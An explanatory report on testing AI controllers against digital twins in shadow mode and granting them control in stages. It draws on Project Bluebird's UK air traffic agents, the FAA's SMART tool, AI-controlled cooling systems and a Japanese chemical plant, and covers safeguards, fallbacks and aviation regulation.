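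Even precise measurements don't show how the system behaves outside the operators' range. Suppose the real valve can't move more than 12 units. With deviations of up to 10 cm, nobody would notice this limit at K = 0.5 or K = 1. At K = 2, the controller would ask for 20 units and get 12, so a tank that otherwise behaved like twin A would go from 10 cm to −2 cm instead of −10 cm. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, prove a general version of this for systems with feedback. They construct pairs of systems that agree in every one of a finite set of experiments but have different answers to the question of interest. So even after experiments, some assumption about how the system works is always necessary.

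### Automatic incumbents

An automatic controller that acts only on logged measurements removes unmeasured confounding, because anyone can recompute its decisions from the log. But if it follows a fixed rule, it always takes the same action in the same situation. Every other action has zero probability, so the bounds on its outcome cover the whole possible range. A human operator's actions usually vary in the same situation, but the team can't fully explain why.

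A change in the target can help show which twin is more accurate. If the operators raise the tank's target by 10 cm, the controller with K = 0.5 moves the valve by 5 units. The level rises by 5 cm in twin A and by 3 cm in twin B, so a single step shows which is closer to the real tank. This works only if the operators did not change the target because of something that also affects the level, such as an expected surge of water. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) notes that many production plants collect data around the clock under feedback, and gives a varying target as one way to make such data informative enough.

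The choice of method still matters. In the course's exercise, which has 10,000 measurements from a known system, a standard model of the right size differed greatly from the true system because it ignored how disturbances behave. A model that included this behavior came very close. Another method produced a peak that the true system does not have, with little apparent uncertainty.

If the controller's target never changes and its rule is simple, the missing variation has to come from small deliberate tests on the real system, which a shadow run excludes by definition. The controller can stay on during these tests. For a simple system with a limit on how much its output may vary, Gustavsson and colleagues found that alternating between two controller settings gave estimates as accurate as adding a random test signal while the controller ran. Except in a special case, both methods were more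 accurate than an experiment without feedback.

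## A full case: AI agents and the twin of UK airspace

Project Bluebird has published work on almost every step towards a shadow run, including the twin, the live feed, the assurance case and an exam that its agents failed. The partners are NATS (the company that controls most of the UK's airspace), the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI) and the University of Exeter. According to the University of Exeter, they began in 2021 with £13.75 million and aimed to build the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials.

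The partners now use "live trials" to mean a shadow run, as Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, explains in Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that an autonomous controller would take a very long time to regulate. The partners therefore want to see how far they can get with one, then step back to more realistic uses. NATS's *Project Bluebird* page describes the agents as future advisers to controllers. Even that role would involve AI more directly in air traffic control than the American tool SMART, which adjusts planned flights to reduce congestion, as WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) explains.

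The system under test may therefore differ from the one NATS eventually uses. A shadow run of an autonomous agent can test whether its decisions are sound, but not whether a busy controller would notice its unsound suggestions.

### What the twin contains

The twin covers London Area Control, the airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet over much of the UK. It has 32 basic sectors, which NATS combines into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One controller usually instructs the aircraft in each of these, often with a second who plans ahead. A tracking system merges data from several radars with the aircraft's own broadcasts, and supplies positions, altitudes, headings and speeds about every 6 seconds. NATS's control system supplies flight plans, the controllers' instructions and the agreements between sectors about where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. The Met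 Office, the UK's weather service, supplies wind forecasts. The archive holds records of more than 20 million flights since 2016.

Pepper and colleagues give the agents about as much uncertainty as a human controller has. An agent sees only the forecast wind, while its aircraft fly in a hidden "true" wind. A simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a realistic delay, and the team can make the pilot misunderstand it.

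The biggest unknown is often the aircraft itself. BADA, the industry's standard model, works out climbs and descents from a balance of energy. Apart from a correction for air temperature, the formula is

rate of climb = f × (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight

where f allows for the power that goes into changing speed instead of height. Take an airliner climbing at a steady 200 metres per second, so that f is 1, with 40 kilonewtons more thrust than drag. At 60 tonnes it climbs about 2,680 feet per minute, and at 70 tonnes about 2,290. After five minutes the heavier aircraft is some 1,900 feet lower, almost twice the minimum vertical separation of 1,000 feet. Controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight, and neither does the twin.

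BADA gives a single answer for each aircraft type. The Bluebird team replaces its values for thrust, drag and airspeed with curves learned from past flights. For drag in a descent, the curve is

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

μ is the average drag at height h, each φ is a typical way in which real flights depart from that average, and each α is how strongly one flight departs in that way. To simulate a flight, the software draws α values at random from the distribution for that aircraft type and solves the energy equation with the resulting drag curve. Repeating this gives a spread of possible trajectories, and setting every α to zero gives a single most likely trajectory.

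The distribution describes an aircraft type, not an individual aircraft. If radar shows a particular Boeing 737 climbing slowly, the twin can't yet infer that it is heavy and adjust its forecast. Pepper and colleagues say this limits the twin's short-term accuracy.

### From the operations room to the simulated sector

For the shadow run, data leave the operations room at Swanwick over a one-way connection. They pass through servers in the same building to a nearby NATS office and then to a commercial cloud, where the researchers work in an isolated area. "There's no way in," Cannon told Karp and Iannotta. The arrangement must meet the UK's cybersecurity standards for critical national infrastructure.

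The team chooses one or more sectors for the agent to control in the twin. The twin replays the real traffic everywhere else. When an aircraft enters one of the agent's sectors, the twin stops copying the real flight and simulates the aircraft until it leaves the airspace. The controllers at Swanwick keep instructing the real aircraft.

This design creates a problem at the sector boundary. If the agent sends an aircraft into the next sector at 31,000 feet, but the human controller sent the real one through at 35,000, the replayed traffic there will not make room for it. An apparent conflict in that sector may therefore be an artifact of the replay rather than the agent's mistake. It is safer to score the agent inside its own sector, and on whether it delivers each aircraft at the agreed place and level.

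Bluebird also relies heavily on working controllers, who helped design the exam for the agents and commented on how the agents controlled traffic. To avoid a leak like the one in Toronto, these controllers should not work the shadowed sector during the run.

### Four layers of evidence

Keane and colleagues divide their assurance case into four layers. The first three correspond to the comparisons used to trace a forecast error to its source, and the fourth concerns the agents.

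| Layer | What the team has to show | What live data add |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The records are complete, relevant and correctly labelled | Live values match the archive for the same hours, and late data trigger a warning |
| Virtual environment | The twin's replay reproduces the recorded traffic | The effect of using forecast winds instead of reconstructed ones |
| Trajectory predictor | Errors along the path, across it and in height are smaller than BADA's, over one radar update and from one instruction to the next | Checks that continue while the twin runs |
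| AI agents | The connection works, the agents perform well and they can explain their plans | A warning to the agents when the traffic leaves the operating domain |

Live data need a separate pipeline because their sources and formats differ from those of the archived data. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to a live data stream, but that they were still developing the twin's ability to handle it.

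The virtual environment also includes invented traffic, which lets the team test situations that are rare in the records. A language model places aircraft on a simplified map of the sector to match a request, such as one aircraft following another while a third crosses their path. The team checks whether the result has the requested number of aircraft, routes and conflicts, in tests with 2 to 30 aircraft. Keane and colleagues require a perfect score for scenarios without conflicts, and GPT-5 achieves it when software flags its mistakes and it can try again. For more complicated requests, controllers must judge the result by eye.

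In the fourth layer, the agents' connection to the twin must deliver every message complete, only once and with the right time, ideally within one radar update, because a lost instruction would otherwise look like a bad decision. The twin then measures performance in several ways. Loss of separation records whether two aircraft came too close. "Technical safety" is stricter and requires that they would stay apart even if the agent gave no further instructions and the forecasts were very inaccurate. Other measures cover the agreed exit levels, aircraft that stray out of the sector, fuel use and the amount of traffic handled. The team has no data on actual fuel use, so it estimates it with BADA.

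An agent must always keep aircraft separated. On the other measures, Keane and colleagues want a statistical test to show that it matches experienced controllers. They would also need to decide in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable.

The agents must also be able to explain their decisions. The twin draws an agent's planned route for an aircraft on a display like the one controllers use, and circles the other aircraft that influenced the plan. An expert can then see whether the agent reacted to the right traffic or only happened to choose a reasonable instruction. Which aircraft are relevant depends on the type of agent, so the team has to check these explanations separately for each type.

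### How accurate the twin has proved

The best-documented results concern the training college, where NATS trains new controllers on a simulator with a fictional sector called Medway. The twin contains copies of the simulator and the sector. Pepper and colleagues took 31 practice exercises, each of which trainees had completed 32 times, and gave the twin the trainees' instructions at the same moments. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet in height would hardly change which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits.

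*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) also gives the share of individual aircraft that stayed within the limits in the three exam exercises.

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs | Mean horizontal error | Mean height error | Aircraft within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
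| 3 | 12 | 0.17 miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The third exercise has the smallest horizontal error but also the most aircraft outside the limits, almost 8%. The team inspected those aircraft by hand to check that the errors had not created or removed a conflict.

These tests compare one simulator with another. The team has the college simulator's code, and in each simulator an aircraft flies the same way every time it receives the same instructions. Close agreement shows that the agents sat nearly the same exam as human trainees, but it gives little evidence of how well the twin predicts real aircraft.

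Pepper and colleagues tested the twin's most likely trajectory against one week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace. Descent is the hardest phase of flight to predict. The twin's mean airspeed error was about 17 knots, compared with 23 for BADA, and its mean error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009. This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute, if it persisted, would put the forecast altitude off by 1,000 feet in less than two minutes.

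The result may well be worse in a live run. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues say the training data covers July to September 2019. Unless the team kept that week out of training, the comparison favours the learned model. The test also used reconstructed winds, which a live twin doesn't have. And a model trained on data from summer 2019 would be predicting traffic in 2026, when airlines may have changed their procedures.

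The team tested the spread of the simulated trajectories on held-out flights. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real times to complete a descent was about 32 seconds. Keane and colleagues also want 95% of real outcomes to fall inside the twin's 95% intervals, which is the more useful test for an agent that has to leave enough room for error.

### The trainee controllers' exam

Before comparing the agents with working controllers, the partners gave the agents the exam that trainees take at the end of a five-month first course. In 15 workshops over a year, the partners worked out with controllers and instructors which parts of the course a machine could be tested on. The examiners graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, but not radio communication or human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

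Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report. A separate assessor read all the reports and marked each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

Two agents took part. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon is an optimiser that keeps adjusting the planned route and levels of every aircraft to find a safe and efficient solution.

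| Agent and date of exam | Areas passed | Areas failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The assessor found no loss of separation by either agent, meaning that no aircraft came too close, but noted that Hawk had given one unsafe instruction and had six times failed to "ensure" separation. The college teaches controllers to give instructions that remain safe if nothing further happens. For example, a controller who wants an aircraft to climb towards another's path can clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other, and the two will stay apart even if the radio fails. Clearing it straight through the other's level, because the forecast has them crossing 7 miles apart, relies on the forecast being right.

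Both agents would have passed a test that only counted separation losses. Each controlled traffic for 90 minutes, and by the rule of three, a run that long without a loss is compatible with a rate of up to two losses an hour. The examiners learned far more from the same runs by judging how much each instruction left to chance.

The partners' explanations of the failure differ somewhat. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Cannon says the agent's design was sound and the problem was processing power. To let one agent keep up with the exam in real time, the team had shortened how far ahead it could plan, and its long-term planning suffered. This may account for some of the poor marks in January, but it doesn't fit Hawk's later progress, because the developers fixed its planning by changing its logic so that it spotted conflicts earlier. Faster computers alone would not have corrected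 instructions that were unsafe in principle.

To check how far instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues also had at least seven of them independently grade 19 recorded runs, some by agents and some by trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, much better than chance but far from complete agreement, and they were about as consistent on agents as on trainees. One instructor's grade is therefore uncertain, which is a good reason to use three runs and a separate assessor. The instructors in the exam itself knew they were watching a machine, so their grading was not blinded.

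*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes a newer agent, Mallard, designed to address the weakness that the examiners found. Before giving an instruction, Mallard simulates every possible instruction in the twin, including a case in which the aircraft gets no further instructions for 15 minutes. It accepts an instruction only if separation holds in all the simulated cases. So far Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and controllers who walked through its decisions found its reasoning similar to their own.

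Testing such an agent in the same twin is partly circular. If the twin makes a certain type of airliner climb too fast, Mallard will approve a climb that the twin predicts will pass above another aircraft in time, and the twin will then show the climb succeeding. The error appears only when the twin is compared with real aircraft. During a shadow run, the team could compare the twin's climb forecasts for that type of airliner with the real climbs that human controllers ordered, although those data can't show what would happen after instructions the controllers never give.

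### What controllers said about realism

The partners also tested an agent on recorded traffic before any live trial. It controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers directed recorded traffic in the sector above. The controllers then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", and the controllers' remarks also improved the twin. Marc Thomas, who leads the twin's development at NATS, told Karp and Iannotta that controllers sometimes pointed out that an aircraft would not have entered where the twin showed it entering, or that a sector had the wrong shape.

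Such comments catch faults that no error measure would detect, since a forecast can be accurate inside a sector with the wrong boundary. They are weaker evidence about the agent. The humans and the agent controlled different traffic at different heights, so nobody could compare their decisions on the same problem.

### The live trial

Keane and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that Bluebird aimed to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace. European projects had already run new systems in shadow mode, so "first" presumably refers to an AI agent in control of the simulated sector. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public information on whether the trial took place or what the results were. In March, NATS reported two awards for the project. In June, NATS (2026) described showing it to visitors from other European air traffic organisations at its research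 laboratory. There is no mention of a live trial in either update. The partners may have run the trial without publishing anything about it, or they may have postponed it.

NATS (2026) announced in January that BLADE, a platform that grew out of Bluebird and uses the twin's technology, had helped to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025. Keane and colleagues' assurance case covers training and testing AI agents, so choosing between human applicants needs its own evidence. A display that favours applicants who play computer games might matter in selection, even though a small error in how an aircraft climbs may not.

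Keane and colleagues' assurance case is unfinished and covers the twin's accuracy but not its safety. They assume that they can assess the twin and each agent separately, but acknowledge that the two may behave unexpectedly together. They also expect the twin to learn from live data one day, but note that current certification processes in Europe and the United States don't allow for a model that changes as it runs. Pepper and colleagues describe certified use of AI agents in live control as a significant long-term challenge.

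One agent reached a beginner's standard in three of the four areas tested in the exam, but not in safety. Pepper and colleagues go further than this evidence when they cite the exam to claim that current agents are already close to human performance in routine situations. The exam comes at the start of training that takes about three years, according to Silicon UK, and the agents sat it without the radio work.

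## Granting control in steps

The team has to decide whether each finding from a shadow run blocks the candidate's promotion, narrows its operating domain or only needs watching. Good results in other areas don't make up for an unsatisfactory safety result.

### From results to a decision

| Finding in the shadow run | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| More dangerous decisions than the plan allows | No promotion |
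| Twin outside its tolerance at the candidate's planning horizon | No role in which the candidate relies on the twin's forecasts |
| The run affected the real system, or its output reached the staff in charge | No promotion until a clean run, because the comparison is unreliable |
| Failures, or too few cases, in one condition such as fog | Promotion without that condition in the operating domain |
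| Small errors that staff notice quickly and can reverse | Promotion, with a limit on how often the errors may occur |

Removing a condition from the operating domain works only if software can recognise the condition before the candidate acts. Fog is easy to recognise, but it can arrive while the candidate is in control, so someone has to be ready to take over. If the candidate fails whenever a sensor has drifted, and nothing detects the drift, the candidate cannot be promoted.

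The same shadow-mode result can justify giving a candidate controller one role but not another. Suppose a run shows that at most 1 in 1,450 of the candidate's decisions is dangerous. At 10,000 decisions a year, that is up to seven dangerous ones. This may be acceptable if staff check every proposal, but it is far too many if the candidate acts alone and the limit is one a year.

*From IT Security to Reality Risk*, by Addington (2026), divides the sign-offs for a twin that acts on a business among several roles. IT operations staff approve the data sources, data scientists and risk officers approve each model version, planners and compliance officers approve the simulation's assumptions, and auditors can start a rollback. Only three practitioners reviewed the scheme, but dividing the roles makes sense. The manager responsible for the real system should sign each promotion, along with a safety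 reviewer who did not build the candidate. The developers supply evidence but shouldn't approve their own work. The signed approval should name the version, the operating domain, the permitted actions and the conditions for withdrawal. It should also have an expiry date, so that someone has to review the evidence again.

### Small tests on the real system

A shadow run cannot test the twin's forecasts for actions nobody took. This is its largest gap, and the team can fill part of it before the candidate gets any authority. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows how a good prediction record can mislead. It describes an AI controller for the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial complex, which chose its actions using neural networks that predicted energy use from the plant's state and the equipment settings.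 The first training data came from the existing rule-based controller, which had left many settings unchanged for the whole period. The networks predicted these data well, but their predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all. This badly hurt the new controller's performance, because it relied on those predictions to choose between settings.

That is close to a good shadow run followed by bad control, although the good score came from stored records. Published cases of a clean live shadow run followed by a failure in control seem to be rare, but that may only be because companies don't report them.

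Luo and colleagues caught the fault by comparing the model's predictions with what they expected from their knowledge of the plant. In one check, they took a moment when the plant was cooling its water to 42°F and used the model to predict how energy use would change if the target were half a degree higher or lower. Such a check takes almost no effort and disturbs nobody, but it is only as reliable as the engineers' expectations.

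Staff can test the twin by slightly changing one setting on the real system, within a range they already consider safe, and comparing the result with a forecast the twin made beforehand. The candidate controller is not involved. The National Academies see value in twins that help choose which data to collect in order to improve decisions. Here, that means testing the change for which two plausible twins give the most different forecasts.

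Suppose a cooling plant supplies water at 42°F and the candidate controller would raise the temperature. The twin predicts that each extra degree saves 2% of the plant's energy. Daily energy use, corrected for weather and occupancy, has a standard deviation of 3%. The team alternates between the old and new settings over four weeks, with 14 days on each, so the measured difference has a standard error of 3 × √(2/14), or about 1.1 percentage points.

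The team can't use the twin's forecast to set the largest safe step, because it is still testing that forecast. Basic physics is enough here. If the airflow and the heat to remove stay the same, the rooms can't warm up by more than the water does. The warmest room is at 72°F, the tenants' contract allows 75°F, and the thermometers may be off by half a degree.

| Change in water temperature | Predicted saving | Chance that four weeks show a saving, if the twin is right | Warmest room, worst case |
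|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5°F | 1% | 14% | 72.5°F |
| 1°F | 2% | 42% | 73°F |
| 2°F | 4% | 94% | 74°F |
| 3°F | 6% | Over 99% | 75°F |

Two degrees is the right step. Three would leave no margin for thermometer error, while one would need 16 weeks to give the same 94% chance. The team can try one degree for a day first, to check that nothing unexpected happens, and go back to 42°F if the thermometer in any room reads 74.5°F.

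If the measured saving is 1%, the 95% interval runs from about −1.2% to 3.2%. The twin's prediction of 4% lies outside that interval, so the twin is wrong about this action, however well it forecast the plant at 42°F. If the measured saving is near 4%, the team has checked the twin only from 42°F to 44°F and only in the weather of those four weeks. A candidate controller that would set 48°F needs further steps, each starting from the last safe setting.

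Many systems don't allow such experiments. A doctor, for example, can't vary a patient's dose just to test a simulator. But staff often regard two actions as equally good, and they can then choose between them at random without expecting a worse result. If air traffic controllers agreed that either a turn or a change of level would work in a certain situation, they could pick one at random each time it arose. Engineers could then compare the effects of the two actions without hidden reasons for the choice distorting the comparison.

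### Advice to a human

The staff in charge don't see the candidate's output during a shadow run, so the run can't show how they will respond to it. They may follow bad advice because the candidate is usually right, or ignore good advice because it was once wrong. Suppose staff alone would choose wrongly in 10 of 100 cases, and the candidate in 8 other cases. Staff who could always tell good advice from bad would make no mistakes. But if the advice corrects only 3 of their own 10 errors, and they follow 6 of the 8 bad suggestions, they make 13 mistakes, more than staff or the candidate would make alone.

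When staff follow the controller's advice, they also produce real outcomes for actions the incumbent would not have chosen. These outcomes are useful but come from a selected sample, because staff accept the advice that seems plausible to them, perhaps for reasons missing from the data.

The Toronto kidney model is at this stage. The hospital planned to run a trial from August 2026 to January 2027 with 322 children up to two years old, according to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2026). The trial had not started recruiting in May 2026. A clinician first writes a plan without the model, choosing between discharge, more ultrasound, invasive tests and surgery. The clinician then sees the model's prediction and may change the plan. A senior clinician, who doesn't know whether the plan changed, makes the final decision.

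The main result is the share of plans that clinicians change after seeing the prediction. Because they write their plans first, the trial can show the prediction's influence, which ordinary use of the tool would not. If clinicians change 10% of 322 plans, the figure is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Some of them might have changed their plans after looking at the case again even without the prediction, though, and the trial has no group that takes a second look without the model.

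The senior clinician is blinded to where a plan came from but still hears what it contains. If the model's output leads the first clinician to drop a scan, the senior clinician discusses a plan without a scan, so the model can still influence the child's care. The trial's second measure, how well the first clinician's decisions agree with the expert's, is also affected because the expert has heard the plan before deciding. The trial can therefore show whether the model changes clinicians' decisions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether children do better.

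### SMART

The FAA's SMART tool went straight into live use in an advisory role. Before choosing a supplier, the agency had three companies build digital twins of American airspace. FAA head Bryan Bedford said that all three matched the real airspace at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity was compared, how far ahead it was predicted and how much error was allowed. It also describes the twins rather than the quality of any recommendation.

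In June, an FAA official promised a "bounded introduction" of SMART, limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). SMART started on 21 September 2026 around Washington's three main airports. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes how it combines 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to suggest ways of reducing delays. FAA staff and local managers are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it.

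On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route control centres. By then it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*. Each flight took only one route, so the saving has to be estimated against a route it didn't take. The 180 flights also amount to fewer than four a day, and even if none of them had a problem, the true rate could still be as high as 1 flight in 60.

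At a hearing on 1 December, a congressman asked Bedford which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford named none. He said that airlines and others wanted to test the tool on more routes, that a safety officer was part of the project, and that SMART is separate from the systems controllers use to keep aircraft apart.

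That separation is a good reason to require less evidence than for a tool that instructs aircraft, but the argument also depends on the human review. The controllers' union told WWNO that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. Lawmakers wrote that some front-line staff heard about it only days beforehand or not at all, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Staff who don't know how a tool works are less likely to catch its mistakes. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that lawmakers also asked in October who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident. That question should be settled before a launch.

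The FAA could still get much better evidence by publishing how many recommendations staff rejected and why. It could also withhold some non-urgent recommendations at random and compare those flights with the rerouted ones, which would show the saving without relying on a forecast.

### Action after approval

At the next step, the candidate controller prepares an exact command and a person releases it unchanged. The team then learns whether the command works on real equipment and what effects it has.

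A Japanese chemical plant used this step before moving to automatic control. Its operators adjusted two valves on a distillation column by hand because the usual automatic controllers could not keep the liquid level steady as the weather changed. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the company's AI first learned on a simulator of the plant. Staff then checked its proposals against their own knowledge, and the operators typed its valve settings into the control system. The AI controlled the valves directly only after this stage.

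Requiring staff to approve each of the controller's proposals adds the risk that approval becomes a habit. Someone who has approved 500 sound proposals in a row may not read the next one carefully. The team can measure this by occasionally inserting a faulty proposal that the software will block whatever the person decides. If staff approve 8 out of 20 of these, they catch only 60%. At that rate, if a candidate controller proposed ten dangerous actions a year, staff would approve about four of them. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.

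Addington's scheme scores each action on its cost and its effect on safety, and the score determines what approval the action needs. The software carries out low-scoring actions at once. For those in the middle, it notifies the operations centre and goes ahead unless someone objects within 30 seconds. The highest-scoring actions need signatures from an operations manager and a risk officer. In a toy simulation of a warehouse, the checks blocked 1.8% of valid actions, but 9.7% when the thresholds were lowered.

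If staff have 30 seconds to veto an action, the controller goes ahead when nobody responds, so the veto protects least when staff are busiest. An action that needs a signature doesn't happen until someone signs. That delay is harmless for a purchase order but could be dangerous for a valve that has to close quickly. For each action, the team therefore has to decide whether acting or waiting is safer when nobody answers.

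### Action within tight limits

Google moved from AI advice to direct AI control of cooling in its data centres. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment and staff decided whether to use them. This cut the energy used by those cooling systems by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could do this itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the actions it selects to the data centre.

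Google gave the system a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings. Savings began at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months. These figures compare the system with the cooling plants' past performance, so some of the improvement may come from other changes. The earlier 40% figure may use a different baseline.

Luo and colleagues used a stronger design for their two sites. They alternated the old and new controllers daily for three months. They dropped the first two hours after every change, so that one controller's effects were not attributed to the other, and compared only hours with similar temperature and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved least on hot days with high demand, when the equipment was already running near its maximum and the AI had few options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning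 For Economics* (2026) points out that this evidence comes from two live experiments, not a lasting rollout. The team also retrained the AI every day and repaired software during the trial, so the results describe a controller that kept changing.

Direct control within limits shows for the first time how the candidate handles situations caused by its own actions, which a shadow run can only simulate. Harm may now occur before anyone reacts, so the limits have to be tight enough that the worst permitted sequence of actions is still tolerable. A limit of 2°F per change is not enough if the candidate can make a change every five minutes, because it could move the temperature by 24°F in an hour, so the team also has to limit the total change.

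The chemical plant's AI ran the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. Operators called managers several times to ask if they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Before a trial, the team should tell operators that they may stop the candidate controller at any time without asking permission or giving a reason, and it should count each stop as a result of the trial.

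### Safeguards at the handover

Some limits must hold even if the candidate controller is completely wrong, so they have to be enforced outside it. Google's system checks each action against the operators' safety rules, and then the data centre's local control system checks it against its own rules. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on the actions themselves, which software could always enforce, and 24 on future readings such as temperatures, which it could only predict. The AI's planning can't guarantee that those readings stay within limits, so the plant also needs a device that reacts to the actual readings.

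Combined limits can also leave the controller with no permitted action, as happened in Luo and colleagues' trial. The design has to state what the equipment does in that case. Holding the last setting may be safe for a cooling tower but not for an aircraft on a converging path.

The fallback controller has to work without the candidate's software, computers and, if possible, sensors. Luo and colleagues found that temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. If the candidate and the fallback read the same faulty thermometer, both would act on the wrong temperature. Google falls back on the rules that previously ran its cooling, and transfers control gradually because a sudden change of settings can disturb the system. Alternating days also keeps the fallback reliable, because it is used regularly.

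Before the handover, the team should write down the conditions for withdrawing the controller's authority. Typical ones are a broken limit, late data, a situation outside the operating domain, more failures than planned and a human decision to stop. If these are left to judgement at the time, people are more likely to excuse each case.

The twin should keep running after the handover. At each step, it forecasts the effect of the candidate's command, and software compares the forecast with the measurement. This tests the twin on the candidate's own choices, which the shadow run could not do. Addington's scheme includes a safety stop if the result differs too much from the forecast. The threshold should be set to keep false stops rare. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a check that wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 would interrupt it every three or four days, and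 staff would soon be tempted to switch the check off. At 1 in 10,000, a false stop would come about every five weeks. The comparison can miss a problem if the twin and the candidate rely on the same faulty sensor, because the forecast and measurement may then agree while the real system goes wrong.

### Full control

At the last step, the team removes the special limits and stops alternating the candidate with the old controller. The candidate then runs through whole seasons and rare conditions, and slow effects such as equipment wear begin to appear in the record.

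The chemical plant came close to this. Staff installed an improved version of the AI in April 2022, and after nearly a year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted it. The company reports that the plant uses 40% less steam, but gives no details of the comparison. The AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. Its authority is still limited, because the safety equipment is separate from it and staff can return to normal control at any time.

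Giving the candidate full control also removes the comparison that justified it, because the team no longer sees the effects of the old controller's choices. Staff lose practice too, and may be unable to take over when the candidate fails in an unusual situation, which is when they would need the most skill. Returning control to the old controller or to staff on a few randomly chosen days each month would help with both problems. The team can also run the old controller in shadow mode to see when the two controllers begin to disagree.

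### What the rules require

Aviation has the most detailed guidance, but much of it is still in draft. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes four levels of AI:

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automates information, with no link to decisions | None |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Advice |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Action within limits |
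| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Full control |

A system that needs approval before it acts falls somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. The levels describe the role a system will have, so a shadow run should produce evidence for the level the candidate is meant to reach, even though it has no authority during the run.

EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace, and the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each field of aviation. Guidance on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026 on a draft covering operations where the human is remote or absent.

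EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. This supports a light procedure for a tool like SMART, provided that reviewers actually check its output this way. EASA also warns that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the planned human role is realistic in abnormal situations, and who is responsible for the decision under advanced automation.

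Road rules also grant authority in stages. California issues separate permits for testing automated cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The system has to ask the driver to take over before the car reaches the edge of the system's operating domain. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop by itself, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

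### Where the steps should end

Many engineers see the shadow run as a stage on the way to control, and the industrial cases support this view. Google's operators found the AI's advice too laborious to follow. At the chemical plant, staff say the AI, unlike a person, can operate both valves at once, so the plant got much of the benefit only after the AI had direct control. In both places, a mistake usually develops slowly enough for staff or automatic equipment to step in, and the old controller can take over within minutes.

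Others think some software should never have control authority. Asch and colleagues and SMART's developer, for instance, give their own tools none. One argument is that leaving out the control connection removes something that could fail or be attacked. Another is that authority tends to grow once a system is in place. SMART expanded from three airports to the whole country in 50 days, although its role is still advisory.

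Once staff act on the forecasts of a system left permanently in shadow mode, the system is giving advice and needs the evidence required for the advisory step. A true shadow run can be permanent only as a test, for instance to check each new version or to warn of changes in the real system.

Whether to give an AI more control depends mostly on how quickly an error becomes irreversible and whether an independent fallback can take over before then. In cooling plants, errors become irreversible slowly enough for a fallback to take over. Keeping aircraft apart is much less suitable, because two converging aircraft leave too little time for a human controller who has been out of practice for months to work out the traffic.
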